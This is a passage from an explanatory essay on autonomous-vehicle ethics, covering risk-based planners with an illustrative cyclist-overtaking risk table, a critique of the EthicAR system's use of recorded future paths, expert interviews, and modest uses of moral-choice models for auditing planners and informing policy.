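Still, the preprint shows why the first premise has to come before any training. The researchers could train the same policy to follow a rule or to please its raters, and they could not tell from any accuracy score which target was right.

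### Planners that spread risk

Other engineers give the car a way to compare risks, and avoid asking it to choose a victim. For each possible path, the planner estimates how likely the car is to hit each person and how serious the injury would be. Multiplying the two gives that person's risk. A 2% chance of an injury with a severity of 0.8, for example, is a risk of 0.016, or 16 thousandths. These invented figures, also in thousandths, are for a car behind a cyclist:

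| Manoeuvre | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake within the lane | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| Overtake partly across the centre line | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Overtake in the opposite lane | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Stay behind the cyclist | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the car overtakes, a planner that minimises the total risk moves partly across the centre line. One that protects whoever is worst off uses the opposite lane, where nobody's risk exceeds 7. Staying behind is safest for both people but takes longer, so the designers must also decide how much risk a shorter journey is worth.

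*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes two earlier planners of this kind. One scores each path on several criteria, weighted according to regional guidelines, including total risk, protection of the worst-off, equal treatment and responsibility for the danger. The other ranks road users by priority and reduces their risks in that order.

Li and Okhrin's own system, EthicAR, learns from recordings of real traffic. It is designed to maximise driving performance, including goals such as safety and efficiency, while keeping the expected risk to all road users below a set limit. It chooses a target speed and a position on the road, and conventional control software steers the vehicle. They report that EthicAR reduced ethical risk compared with other methods.

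However, the planner receives the actual future paths of pedestrians and cyclists from the recordings, with some random noise added, instead of having to predict them. This is a form of leakage, since no car on the road has that information. If a pedestrian suddenly stepped onto a crossing, as in the Waterloo videos, the planner would already have their approximate path. The risk reduction could therefore be smaller in real traffic.

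Risk-based planners still require someone to make an ethical choice between minimising total risk and minimising the worst-off person's risk. The earlier problem with cyclists' helmets also remains. If a helmet lowers the expected severity of an injury, a planner that minimises total risk may pass closer to cyclists who wear one. A severity estimate that depended on age would also reintroduce a personal characteristic that German law excludes.

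But these planners have advantages over a classifier trained on crash dilemmas. They can work with uncertain outcomes, and they act in ordinary traffic, long before a crash is unavoidable. They also come closer to what the commission said might be justifiable, because they can lower the risk to everyone before any victim is identifiable.

### What developers do, and what the models are good for

*According to Whose Morals?* cites earlier research in which developers focus on avoiding collisions, not on ethical choices. Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, six of them from industry, about a car stuck behind a cyclist. A double yellow line forbids overtaking, the opposite lane is empty, and the passenger has to be on time for a meeting. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about obeying the line. They were giving opinions about what a car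 should do, not describing existing software.

No study in this literature documents a vehicle in service that uses a classifier trained on choices in crash dilemmas, but one may still exist. Manufacturers' technical documents would be better evidence on whether one does than academic studies.

The models have more modest uses that need only some of the four premises. One is to audit a planner. Engineers could run the planner through thousands of simulated scenes and list those where it does something the model predicts most people would reject. For example, a planner might treat a dog in the road like a cardboard box, while the model predicts that 90% of people would accept a dented bumper to save the dog. The engineers would then look at the scene and decide whether the planner, the model or the public was wrong. A wrong prediction would waste some of their time, but it would not directly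 affect how a car drives.

A model can also find contested cases by predicting where people will divide about evenly. Designers will need to justify publicly any setting they choose for these cases. They should confirm the split with a new survey, because a model with poor features also gives predictions near one half. The Ethics Commission suggested that a neutral body keep a central catalogue of scenarios and use it to develop common standards and acceptance tests. Contested cases would be good candidates for this catalogue.

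Finally, the choices can inform policy. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest in their *Response* that data on people's choices can help decide between conflicting moral theories, draw attention to things the theories neglect, such as the value of animals, and show where a theory contradicts a society's intuitions. The commission's members, for instance, could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and it can save only some of them. A survey of a representative sample could show legislators how the public divides on that question and what reasons people give, though legislators would still have to decide whether those reasons are good.
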